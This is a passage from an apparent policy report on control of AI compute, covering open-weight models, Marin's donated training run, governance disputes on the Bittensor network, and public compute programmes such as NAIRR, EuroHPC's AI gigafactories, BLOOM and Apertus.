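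OpenRouter's figures also leave out anyone who runs a model on their own machine, as well as companies that deal directly with a model's developer or host. Asplund describes OpenRouter in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* as a wholesale marketplace, separate from the gateways that large companies run behind their own firewalls. The figures are therefore evidence that developers choose open-weight models, but they don't measure how many people run them at home.

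The requests that OpenRouter does count go to hosting services, which may belong to the model's developer or to a company such as Together AI or Fireworks that runs other developers' open-weight models for a fee. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models through Together and Fireworks. In May 2026, it wrote that demand for open-weight models might be surging.

Data centres have a cost advantage over home computers. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Willison's computer read 16.8 gigabytes about 25 times a second, or roughly 430 gigabytes per second, to serve one person. A data centre can read the weights once and use them to produce the next token for dozens of people at once. A home computer also sits idle for most of the day, while a data centre can serve other customers when one is inactive. Running a model at home therefore makes most sense for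 people who care about privacy or independence, or who already own a suitable machine.

### What a copy of the weights protects against

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware owns, uses and controls the system, so the developer can't raise the price, change the model or switch it off. The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* describes how the American government and Anthropic each restricted access to frontier models within two weeks in 2026. Many businesses and governments responded by speeding up efforts to get AI "that no one else can terminate".

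Closed models can also get worse without the user knowing. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recalls an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers for users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski's objection was that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. (Permanent copies have a cost as well, since nobody can recall a dangerous model.)

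People who rent hardware to run an open-weight model have weaker protection than people who own it. Their host can cut them off, but they can take the same model to another host. In Besanson's model of foreclosure, a supplier can harm a customer only up to the cost of switching, and open weights make that cost small. But this protection depends on other hosts having spare chips. If Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the available capacity, a company with a free copy of Kimi K3 may not find anywhere affordable to run it.

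### What "open" leaves out

The word "open" covers very different releases. Epoch AI separates open-weight models that anyone may use freely from those whose licences restrict use, such as Google's Gemma 4. Even with a permissive licence, users may still not know how the developer made the model. Llama and Gemma came without the training data and code, as Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) points out, while projects such as OLMo and LLM360 published much more. Without the data and code, outsiders can adapt a model but can't reproduce it or fully check what went into it. Akimitsu cites 2024 work by Widder and colleagues arguing that talk of open models obscures the concentration of the computing and infrastructure those models depend on.

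Users also have no guarantee that developers will release the weights of future models. Meta stopped offering downloads with Muse Spark, and Alibaba now withholds the weights of some Qwen models. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to run short of money first, possibly by late 2026, and thinks the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. Existing copies would keep working but fall further behind newer models.

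### Marin's donated training run

Marin is an attempt to train large models whose release doesn't depend on a company. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024, and the non-profit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the project provides its model weights, intermediate model versions, data recipe and code. It also publishes experiments as they happen, including failed ones.

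Marin started training its 535-billion-parameter model in mid-August 2026, and Open Athena announced the run in September. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, finished on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens. That was almost four weeks ahead of schedule. Huxiu puts the planned compute at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is between five and six times the total for Covenant-72B and a little under half of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Donated chips in one place therefore supported a much larger training run than volunteers had managed over the internet.

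Finishing this stage doesn't show how useful the model will be, because the training that turns it into an assistant comes afterwards. The best guide so far is Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model that Marin released in October. Its developers estimate that it is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size (Feuer, 2026, *Post-Training in the Open*). At 4 bits, Snowball takes up about 36 gigabytes, so it would fit on a well-equipped home computer. Dial says the larger model is meant to approach the frontier, not to become users' first choice.

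The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the chips for the large run. Marin got 768 Nvidia GB200 chips, hosted by the cloud company CoreWeave, and had to produce the best model it could by December. Dial's team allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 for delays, and chose the model's size partly to fit that schedule. Hall (2026) explains in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team also had to move its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's. Google had donated computing for Marin's earlier models, and Hall writes that by the end of that period the team had more or less exhausted what it could do with one full-time employee and borrowed machines.

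Marin depends on other organisations for data too. Held (2026) reports in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that it starts from 152 open datasets, but most of the text comes from a handful of laboratories. Feuer adds that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and other new laboratories buy theirs from brokers.

Hall says the foundation's grant covers computing for the coming year. If it isn't renewed, everyone keeps the models, code and records of what worked. These would save the next team a lot of trial and error, but that team would still need hundreds of chips for about three months. Konwinski calls for a research commons, backed by public investment, philanthropy and companies, where top researchers could work at the frontier without joining one of a few private laboratories. But he accepts that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest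 laboratories' budgets.

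## Who controls the token-based computing networks

Participants in the Covenant-72B run earned tokens on Bittensor, a network that pays strangers for AI work. It keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019 and borrowed its design from Bitcoin, according to Fortune (2025). Just as Bitcoin creates coins for people whose machines secure its records, Bittensor creates tokens, called TAO, for people who answer prompts, store data or train models.

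### How strangers get paid

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each for one kind of work. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) explain that a subnet's owner writes its rules, miners do the work, and validators score it. Validators commit tokens, called stake, and other holders can lend them more in return for a share of their earnings. At the time of the study, miners received 41% of a subnet's new tokens, validators 41% and the owner 18%.

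When validators disagree about a miner, the network finds the stake-weighted median of their scores and cuts any higher score down to it. Suppose one validator holds 60% of the stake and gives a miner 0.2, while two others hold 25% and 15% and give it 0.5 and 0.9. The median is 0.2, so the network cuts the other two scores to 0.2. A validator with most of the stake can therefore hold down any miner's pay. Validators also earn more when they agree with the stake-weighted majority, which discourages both careless scoring and honest dissent.

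Training is harder to score than answers to prompts, because an update to a model is just a long list of numbers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced Gauntlet, the procedure that Covenant AI later used. Steeves was one of the authors, and so was Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder. Gauntlet's basic measure is how much an update lowers the model's error:

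score = *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w* − *k* × *d*)

Here *L* is the error on a random sample of text, *w* is the shared model, *d* is the participant's pseudo-gradient and *k* is a small number. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the score is 0.004.

These scores vary a lot between rounds, and the validator can test only a few participants each time (five in the first trial). Gauntlet therefore ranks those participants and updates a long-term rating for each, much as chess federations rate players. It multiplies this rating by a second number, which tracks whether the participant trained on its assigned text. Each time a participant sends an update late or works from an outdated copy of the model, the second number falls by a quarter, so five failures in a row cut it by about three-quarters.

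The final scores determine pay:

share of pay = (score − lowest score)² ÷ the sum of the same quantity for everyone

In Lidin and colleagues' system, each participant's share of the payout is proportional to the square of how far they score above the lowest participant. Participants who are 3, 2 and 1 points above the lowest get 64%, 29% and 7%. Lidin and colleagues chose squares so that somebody with ten GPUs would run them as one strong participant instead of ten weak ones. In the first trial, which trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters, only the top 15 participants' updates changed the model in each round. Favoring strong participants helps training, but it also steers money toward people who already have a lot of hardware.

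### Where control can gather

In that trial, the validator with the most stake published the list of accepted participants and the official copy of the model for newcomers. Lidin and colleagues treated this as a simplification that later versions could remove.

The storage service was another weak point. Lidin and colleagues explain that each participant in Covenant-72B uploaded its updates to its own Cloudflare account, where the others could download them. This avoided trouble with firewalls and gave every update a reliable time stamp, but a Cloudflare outage could have stopped the run. The first trial's software worked with any storage that followed a common standard, so the run could probably have moved to another provider, with some disruption.

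Control over new tokens is more valuable. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how many each subnet received. Since then, the amount has depended on market demand for each subnet's own token. Subnet owners also have a lot of say within their subnets. An October 2026 upgrade, listed in Bittensor's *Releases*, lets them take up to 33% of their subnet's new tokens and change the split once a week, as long as miners get at least 33%.

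Whoever can upgrade the software can change all these rules. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, as of December 2024, changes were proposed by the Triumvirate, three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which develops the network. A majority of a Senate of large validators then had to approve them. Each Senate seat required more than 2% of all stake, so the Senate could have at most 49 members. By mid-2026, the developers had removed the Senate's vote from the software. According to the newer version of *Governance*, token holders have no vote on upgrades, and privileged changes go through three keys that all belong to the foundation.

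### Covenant AI's departure

The cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained credited Covenant-72B with a 90% rise in TAO's price in March 2026 and reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had praised it. On 9 April, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor.

The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's allegations that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate in practice and changed the network whenever he chose. Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by suspending new tokens for its subnets, removing its power to moderate its community channels, deprecating its subnet infrastructure and timing large token sales to coincide with their conflicts. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

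Steeves denied it the next day, saying he could not suspend a subnet's tokens and had not forced Covenant out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Other subnet owners took his side. Will Squires, whose company runs three subnets, said Steeves had funded Covenant's training subnet, Templar, written its first payment rules and hired its first staff, as quoted in TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. Bittensor's supporters also accused Covenant of selling about $10 million of tokens as it left. macrozack's pro-Bittensor newsletter, *Breaking of the Covenant*, gives a similar figure of 37,000 TAO, worth about $11 million that night. Neither Squires, whose business depends on Bittensor, nor Dare was a neutral witness.

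Steeves had already conceded part of Dare's argument early in 2026, when he announced that he had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive. He said the network wasn't fully decentralised, because the foundation still ran key machines and paid for development (TAO Daily, *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*). The dispute is over whether he also controlled the other two keyholders. Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the day of Dare's announcement with documents from several whistleblowers, traced 38 of 41 upgrades since 2023 to infrastructure under Steeves's control. It alleged that the other two keyholders had signed within minutes and without public discussion. If that's right, the extra keys provided little visible check, although the three may have talked privately beforehand.

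The allegation about suspended tokens is harder to assess. On a community call the following week, Steeves complained that Covenant was still collecting its 18% owner's share, because the software offered no way to replace an owner (TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers*). If so, nobody had shut off those payments by then. But a large holder could also have reduced them by selling, because a subnet's income depended on demand for its token. A questioner on the call described Steeves as a top holder of Templar's token, so his sales could have cost Covenant money even if he was right that he couldn't suspend its payments.

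### New owners and new rules

Four days after Covenant left, Steeves rebuilt the training subnet himself, renamed it Teutonic and promised a trillion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. Some people connected to Templar moved to another network, according to that network's own account in OpenAgents' *OAPN #3 — Templar Merge*.

Steeves also proposed a way for token holders to replace a subnet's owner. Holders would lock up their tokens in support of a candidate, whose "conviction" would be the number of tokens multiplied by time. The score used to decide ownership would peak halfway through the lock, so a rich buyer couldn't take over a subnet overnight. The proposal would apply first to Covenant's three subnets. Steeves argued that a hostile buyer would be stuck with locked tokens while everyone else sold.

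But the foundation kept control of the important settings. In May, Steeves planned to let any candidate with 10% conviction qualify, but only after a further privileged command had enabled takeovers (TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*). An August upgrade set the threshold at 18% for a single account. Before the foundation changed the software, there was no way to change Covenant's ownership, so it had seemed permanent.

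Steeves also promised a voting system for the whole network by summer. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* would let a hand-picked group of up to 20 people submit proposals, which two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve. Up to 32 reviewers, drawn from the largest stakeholders and the owners of the most valuable subnets, could then cancel a change if 51% of them (17 people if all seats were filled) objected within a day or two. Otherwise the change would take effect automatically. The reviewers couldn't make proposals themselves, and in an earlier draft the foundation controlled most of the accounts that could (TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*). Bittensor's list of releases through October 2026 doesn't include the new system.

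### How stake and votes are distributed

Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, measured concentration in Bittensor using 6.7 million daily records for 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake.

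Those percentages exaggerate the concentration somewhat, because thousands of miners take part with little stake. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which small wallets hardly affect, the median subnet scored 886, the equivalent of about 11 equal holders. American regulators wouldn't call a market with that score highly concentrated. However, 11 holders could easily coordinate, and the most concentrated subnet scored almost 10,000. Counting wallets also doesn't show how many people hold stake, because one person can own many wallets and a validator's wallet may contain stake from many lenders. Those lenders can move their stake elsewhere if they object to how the validator behaves.

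Lui and Sun also tested whether better work earns larger rewards. For miners, reward had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake but only 0.1 to 0.3 with performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The study measured performance by how far validators trusted a miner, so it had no independent measure of quality. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet, but a large holder could get around a cap by opening more wallets. Their data end the day before Bittensor moved to market-based token issuance, so the distribution may have changed since.

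Giving every token a vote wouldn't necessarily spread power either. Many blockchain projects already do this as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Token holders vote on proposals, and software can carry out the result. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of DAOs. In one study of 342 DAOs, voters who each had more than 5% of the vote on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Average turnout was 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary corporations. Another study, of 872 DAOs, found that in 7.5% of them, developers, administrators and other insiders had, on average, enough votes to decide the outcome alone.

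Votes attached to tokens can also be bought. In 2024, a trader known as Humpy bought enough tokens in Compound, a lending service, to pass a proposal to move part of its reserves to a vault under his control. He dropped the plan within days under a deal with Compound, before any money moved. DAOs have been better at raising money for a single purpose. ConstitutionDAO collected more than $40 million within days to bid for a copy of the US Constitution, lost the auction and refunded its contributors. Running a computing network requires years of decisions about pay and software, and few token holders vote on them.

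### Who pays for the computing

Miners whose work is paid for by customers could move their machines to another network that serves the same customers, but miners who rely on newly created tokens for income depend on whoever sets the rules for creating them.

The evidence of paying customers on Bittensor is thin, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the network. Steeves has said that in 2023 and 2024 some of the best subnets were essentially spending their tokens on credits from OpenAI, one of the big laboratories Bittensor was meant to replace. He says things have improved, and his main example is Chutes, a subnet that runs open-weight models and, he claims, answers more requests for them than any other provider in the world. But a count of requests doesn't show what customers paid, and Chutes was the subnet that received the most new tokens. In April 2026, macrozack passed on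 a claim that a different subnet, Bitcast, was the first on Bittensor to make a profit, which would mean Chutes had not yet made one, but he had not seen the figures.

Until July 2026, subnets could earn new tokens while doing nothing useful. An upgrade that month cut off subnets whose tokens had too little market demand, but that demand can come from speculators as well as customers. The same problem affects usage figures for marketplaces such as Akash, where independent owners rent out servers. A rental is good evidence of demand only if the customer is spending their own money rather than a grant or token reward from the project.

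Covenant AI's exit shows that distributed hardware gave people on Bittensor limited independence. The miners kept their chips, the engineers could work elsewhere, and anyone could still download the finished model. But none of them could take the subnet or its token market with them, and the foundation still controlled the network's rules.

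## The record of publicly funded computing power

Governments can pay for computing power out of taxes, so their programmes don't depend on token buyers or a foundation. American defence agencies funded early supercomputers long before chatbots existed, and national laboratories went on to use such machines for climate research and nuclear weapons simulations. When AI models became too expensive for universities, governments set up new programmes specifically for AI.

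### Four forms of public compute

Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, count any scheme as public compute if government money gives chosen groups access to computing power. The definition leaves open who owns the machines. Drawing on policy documents and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, they distinguish four forms:

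| Form | Who owns the machines | Who uses them | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research supercomputers | governments and public laboratories | mostly academic researchers and government agencies | the laboratories and research funders |
| AI-specific facilities | governments and universities, sometimes with companies donating time | AI researchers and some small companies | research funders, within what donors offer |
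| Distributed networks | cities, or many small private owners | local companies and universities | local authorities or the separate owners |
| Vouchers for commercial cloud | cloud companies | anyone the government approves | the government chooses the users, and the cloud company sets most other terms |

A general supercomputer can switch between kinds of research as needs change, but only if it has suitable chips. Britain's ARCHER2 has only CPUs, which are poor at AI work, and some people now think it was the wrong choice. An AI-specific facility avoids that problem, but its planners must guess future demand. Most researchers and start-ups need only a small group of GPUs.

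Distributed networks differ a lot in who runs them. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that Chinese cities had launched more than 30 AI computing centres by August 2025. These centres work within a national plan, whereas India's Open Cloud Compute project connects very small, privately owned data centres with little central coordination.

Vouchers are the quickest form of public funding to set up, and they don't require the government to choose hardware. But when chips are scarce, some of the subsidy can go to cloud companies through higher prices.

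### How large the programmes are

By Epoch AI's count, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 10,000 of them are 0.05% of the total. On that scale, the main programmes outside China look like this:

| Programme or machine | Chips | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource, United States | about 5,000 H100-equivalents | 0.025% |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 | 0.03% |
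| Alps, Switzerland | about 10,750 | 0.05% |
| Four large EU supercomputers | about 37,000 H100-equivalents | 0.19% |
| IndiaAI Mission | about 38,000 chips of mixed types | roughly 0.2% |
| CalCompute, California | none | 0% |

The American figure comes from Nagar and Eaves. The others are based on chip counts that governments and computing centres announced between 2022 and early 2026. The EU figure is converted from the chips in JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, and including newer European machines would raise it. The table also leaves out the US Energy Department's largest supercomputers, which are mostly used for other kinds of science.

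The programmes in the table add up to about 0.5% of the world's AI compute. Google alone had about 50 times as much.

### The American programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Davies and Vipra put the pilot's initial funding at $110 million, with $30 million from the federal government and $80 million in contributions from companies. Josh You estimates that Anthropic was spending about the same amount on compute and infrastructure every day in the third quarter of 2026.

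Researchers, teachers, students, non-profits and some small businesses can apply, and reviewers choose projects on merit. Successful applicants get time on government supercomputers or cloud credits donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. NSF therefore has a say in who uses the resource, but the companies decide how much they donate.

Nagar and Eaves calculated that NAIRR provided 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, which they equated to roughly 5,000 H100 chips. They judged this too little for the whole American research community. Their conversion fits the slower of the two common versions of the H100; with the faster version, the total would be about 3,800.

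NSF counts more than 800 research projects since the launch. The San Diego Supercomputer Center counts about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). If 900 teams had shared 5,000 chips evenly and at the same time, each would have had five or six. That is enough to study or adapt a medium-sized open-weight model, but not to train a large one. Both counts come from organisations that run the programme, and neither measures what the projects achieved.

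In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego centre $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The money pays for a national portal, user support and coordination but, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, not for chips. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that a separate $100 million programme will support ten regional hubs at first. At the price Epoch AI has used for a rack of Nvidia's recent chips, $100 million would buy about 2,400 chips, leaving nothing for buildings, electricity or staff.

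NSF also asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review its computing strategy. The Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026) found that the number of researchers who need these machines and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

### Europe's AI factories

The European Union and its partner countries buy supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC. By July 2026, it had deployed 12 and was setting up 19 "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with technical help for companies (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Nagar and Eaves put its budget for 2021–27 at about €7 billion. The EU and the participating countries each pay half. Half the computing time goes to researchers based in the EU, and the countries decide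 how to allocate the rest.

Small companies and start-ups can use the AI factories for free. Bayern Innovativ, an innovation agency in Bavaria, describes three levels of access. Beginners get a small allowance for one to three months. Medium-sized projects get up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months, equivalent to running about 23 chips day and night. Larger projects can apply for up to a year of access.

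Demand for help with AI on these machines is strong. In 2026, a European programme called FFplus invited small companies to propose generative AI projects and reached its limit of 250 proposals in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre that takes part. But this doesn't show how many proposals were good, or how many of the companies would have paid for the computing themselves.

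### Britain, India and California

The UK's AI Research Resource mainly serves academic researchers, selected on scientific merit. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. The government plans to expand the resource 20-fold by 2030. Twenty machines of Isambard-AI's size would have been about 0.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and would be a much smaller share by 2030.

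The IndiaAI Mission relies on subsidies, which Davies and Vipra (2024) put at $600 million in *Mapping global approaches to public compute*. The government approves private cloud providers and users, and pays part of the bill for the chips users choose. Users may not resell their computing time. The Indian government says providers have made more than 38,000 chips available, at an average price to users of under a dollar an hour. The chip count doesn't show how many were in use.

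California's CalCompute is still only a plan. Its legal basis is SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. Nagar and Eaves noted that the bill gave no details of the computing cluster and only set up a group to study it. Under the final law, the group's report is due by January 2027.

### The gigafactory tender

Europe's largest plan is to build up to seven AI gigafactories, for which EuroHPC invited bids in July 2026. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three would have at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven are built, they would have at least 600,000 chips in total, at an expected cost of €30 billion.

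Most of that money would be private. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a private consortium pays for, builds and runs each site. The EU promises to buy computing time once the site is working, spending up to 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match that. In return, public authorities get a guaranteed share of the computing time. The programme therefore buys time on machines that private companies can own and will have a large say in running.

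The EU has committed only €1 billion so far. The limits for individual projects are consistent with that figure. Each of the four smaller sites can receive up to €100 million of EU money at first, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives up to €200 million for each of the three larger ones:

4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion

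A second phase would add another €4 billion if the EU's members agree to it in their next long-term budget. The larger sites do not have to reach full size until that phase. Without that money, Europe could end up with a much smaller network than it has announced.

If all seven sites are built in full with chips that each do the work of about 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's B200 roughly does, they would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 7.5% of the world total at the end of 2025. But they would not open until the second half of 2028 at the earliest. If the world total triples every year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, it will reach around 310 million by mid-2028, and the sites' share would be about 0.5%. Newer chips would raise that share, but public authorities would get only part of the computing time.

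### BLOOM and Apertus

Researchers have trained two well-known language models from scratch on public machines. One is BLOOM, released in July 2022. More than 1,000 researchers worked on it in BigScience, a year-long project coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, and trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. According to the project's paper, BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and learned from 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took about three and a half months on 384 chips.

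The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Its developers used up to 4,096 of the chips in the centre's Alps supercomputer, over a third of the machine, and about 6 million chip-hours in total.

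The usual rule of thumb gives the training compute of both models:

BLOOM: 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Apertus: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Apertus therefore took about 16 times as much compute as BLOOM, and 13 times as much as Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet. Compute for frontier models grew faster. In 2022, Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, six or seven times BLOOM's total. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 is about 80 times Apertus's total. The gap is smaller for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which took less than 10^26 FLOP, or at most 16 times Apertus's total.

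Apertus was not meant to beat those models. Its developers reported that it came close to the best fully open models, those published with their data and code, on multilingual tests. They trained it without text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it, including text gathered before the request. Other researchers can check what went into Apertus and retrain it differently, which they can't do with Claude or Grok. Apertus is a success by the lower standard of letting outsiders study AI and develop alternatives.

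Other public machines are large enough for a project like this. Isambard-AI could supply 6 million chip-hours in 46 days. But public programmes usually divide computing time among hundreds of users, so a government that wants one large model has to turn most of them away for a while. EuroHPC has started to concentrate computing time on a small scale, with a competition whose winner gets up to 2.5% of its capacity for a year (EuroHPC JU (2026)). If EuroHPC's total capacity is about 37,000 H100-equivalents, the winner could get roughly 8 million chip-hours, a third more than Apertus used.

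After a public model is trained, somebody also has to run it for its users. A non-profit project called Public AI offers Apertus to the public through a website, using computing power that its partners donate.

### What "public" should mean

Campaigners want public AI to mean more than public funding, and Davies and Vipra collect several of their definitions. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wants public AI to create shared resources, meet the needs of communities that companies neglect, and favour uses in the public interest. The Public AI Network, a group of researchers and campaigners, asks for affordable access, public control over development and a permanent commitment to maintaining what people have built. Common Wealth, a British think tank, argues that the public should own AI itself.

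Apertus meets much of this standard. Anyone can use it, and public universities decided how to build it. Most compute programmes meet less of the standard, because they give people access to machines and ask for little in return. The most common condition is open publication. EuroHPC, for example, lets companies use its research supercomputers if they publish their results. Few programmes ask for a share of any profits.

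### Dependence on the same suppliers

Public programmes can reduce dependence on cloud companies without reducing dependence on chipmakers. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that the gigafactories' chips would still be American. JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI all run on Nvidia chips. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that a government weakens its bargaining position when it asks specifically for AI hardware, because so few companies sell it. Public staff often rely on the same suppliers for training in using the chips.

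Owning the machines still gives some protection. A company that rents out computers, such as SpaceX, can take them back at 90 days' notice, but a chipmaker would find it much harder to disable chips it has already sold. The chipmaker's power is mainly over the buyer's next purchase. Davies and Vipra suggest that governments use some of their computing capacity to test chips from smaller companies, and buy equipment that works with more than one supplier's products. They accept that most countries have almost no chance of making their own advanced chips soon. LUMI, the EU's machine in Finland, shows that a public buyer can at least avoid Nvidia, though its chips come from AMD, which is also American.

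Vouchers do less to weaken the largest cloud companies or reduce dependence on them, because the government pays cloud companies directly. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees had seen governments subsidise deals between large domestic companies and large foreign suppliers that might have happened anyway. A voucher still makes sense for a researcher who needs eight GPUs for a month, because building a data centre for that would be wasteful.

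The gigafactories could have a similar problem even though they are new sites. The tender lets hyperscalers be major customers from the start, and their services may be exempt from the sites' rules on European control. Open Future argues that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to include those Europe wants to depend on less. Bidders with only a few large customers must explain how they will attract more European customers over time. Whether that works will depend on the contracts, because a hyperscaler that pays for most of a site's first years will be hard to replace.

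### Delay

Supercomputer purchases have traditionally taken more than five years, long enough for several generations of AI chips to be released and replaced. The European Commission dates the gigafactory plan to February 2025. If the first site opens in the second half of 2028, it will have taken about three and a half years. If the world's AI compute tripled every year, it would grow 47-fold in that time.

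Interest has since fallen. About 70 companies responded to the original idea, but by June 2026 only around ten groups were likely to bid, and at least two of them had doubts, according to The Next Web's *The EU's €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The lack of bids is weaker evidence of failure than it appears, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

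Two weeks later, EuroHPC moved the deadline for the four smaller sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). It kept the December deadline for the larger ones. At that point, a shortage of committed public money was delaying the project at least as much as any shortage of bidders.

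The EU's own auditors had warned about such problems in a 2024 report on the EU's AI investments as a whole. heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* describes their criticism of outdated and vague targets, poor coordination and weak monitoring. The report predates the gigafactory plan, so it can't show how well the plan is going.

Public projects can move faster. The British government announced Isambard-AI in 2023 and opened the full machine less than two years later. The project had one country's budget, one host university and one main supplier. But politics can also interrupt a project. In 2024, a new British government shelved a larger supercomputer in Edinburgh, whose cost Davies and Vipra put at around £900 million. It revived the project in 2025 with £750 million.

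### Who benefits, and who decides

A public computer can end up serving people who already know how to use one. Davies and Vipra found that programmes sometimes fail to reach their intended users, and that many researchers lack the skills to run large jobs. NAIRR has responded with training and outreach to lesser-known universities. Its users come from all 50 states, but that figure doesn't show how computing time was divided among them.

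Large companies could also train models on publicly funded computers and keep the profits. The simplest safeguard is to require users to publish their findings and share their models. Stricter conditions might drive away companies with useful projects, while weaker ones let companies use public subsidies to build private products. Davies and Vipra also want independent boards, with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies, to allocate computing time by published criteria.

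Such boards would also help with the objection that public compute gives power to the state. A deputy director of the new NAIRR centre described the centre as aligned with the Genesis Mission, the White House's programme for using AI in science. That isn't sinister, but researchers whose work doesn't fit the current government's priorities may find computing time harder to get. The centre will have a user forum to collect feedback, but its published plans don't give users a vote.

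The danger of government control over research depends partly on how much other computing power is available. NAIRR has a tiny share of American compute, so a researcher it rejects can go elsewhere if they can pay. A government that owned most of a country's AI chips would have much more power over what people could study. Sharing control among governments also reduces the danger. No single government can decide how EuroHPC uses its machines, though the need for agreement among so many governments is one reason it moves slowly.

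### Pooling national resources

EuroHPC is also the most developed example of countries sharing the cost of compute, which lets small countries use machines they could not afford alone. Eighteen EU members, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, have signed up to buy gigafactory time together.

Some supporters of public AI want to go further and create a laboratory where mid-sized economies train advanced models together. They often compare it to Airbus, which European countries built up to compete with American aircraft makers, or to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member countries fund.

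The computers for a single training run are affordable for such a group. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, would need about 29,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 operations per second × 40% efficiency × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 29,000

That is fewer chips than the EU's four large supercomputers have in total, but they are in four different countries. Buying enough new Nvidia chips would cost around $500 million at the price Epoch AI gives, which Canada, Japan or South Korea could pay alone.

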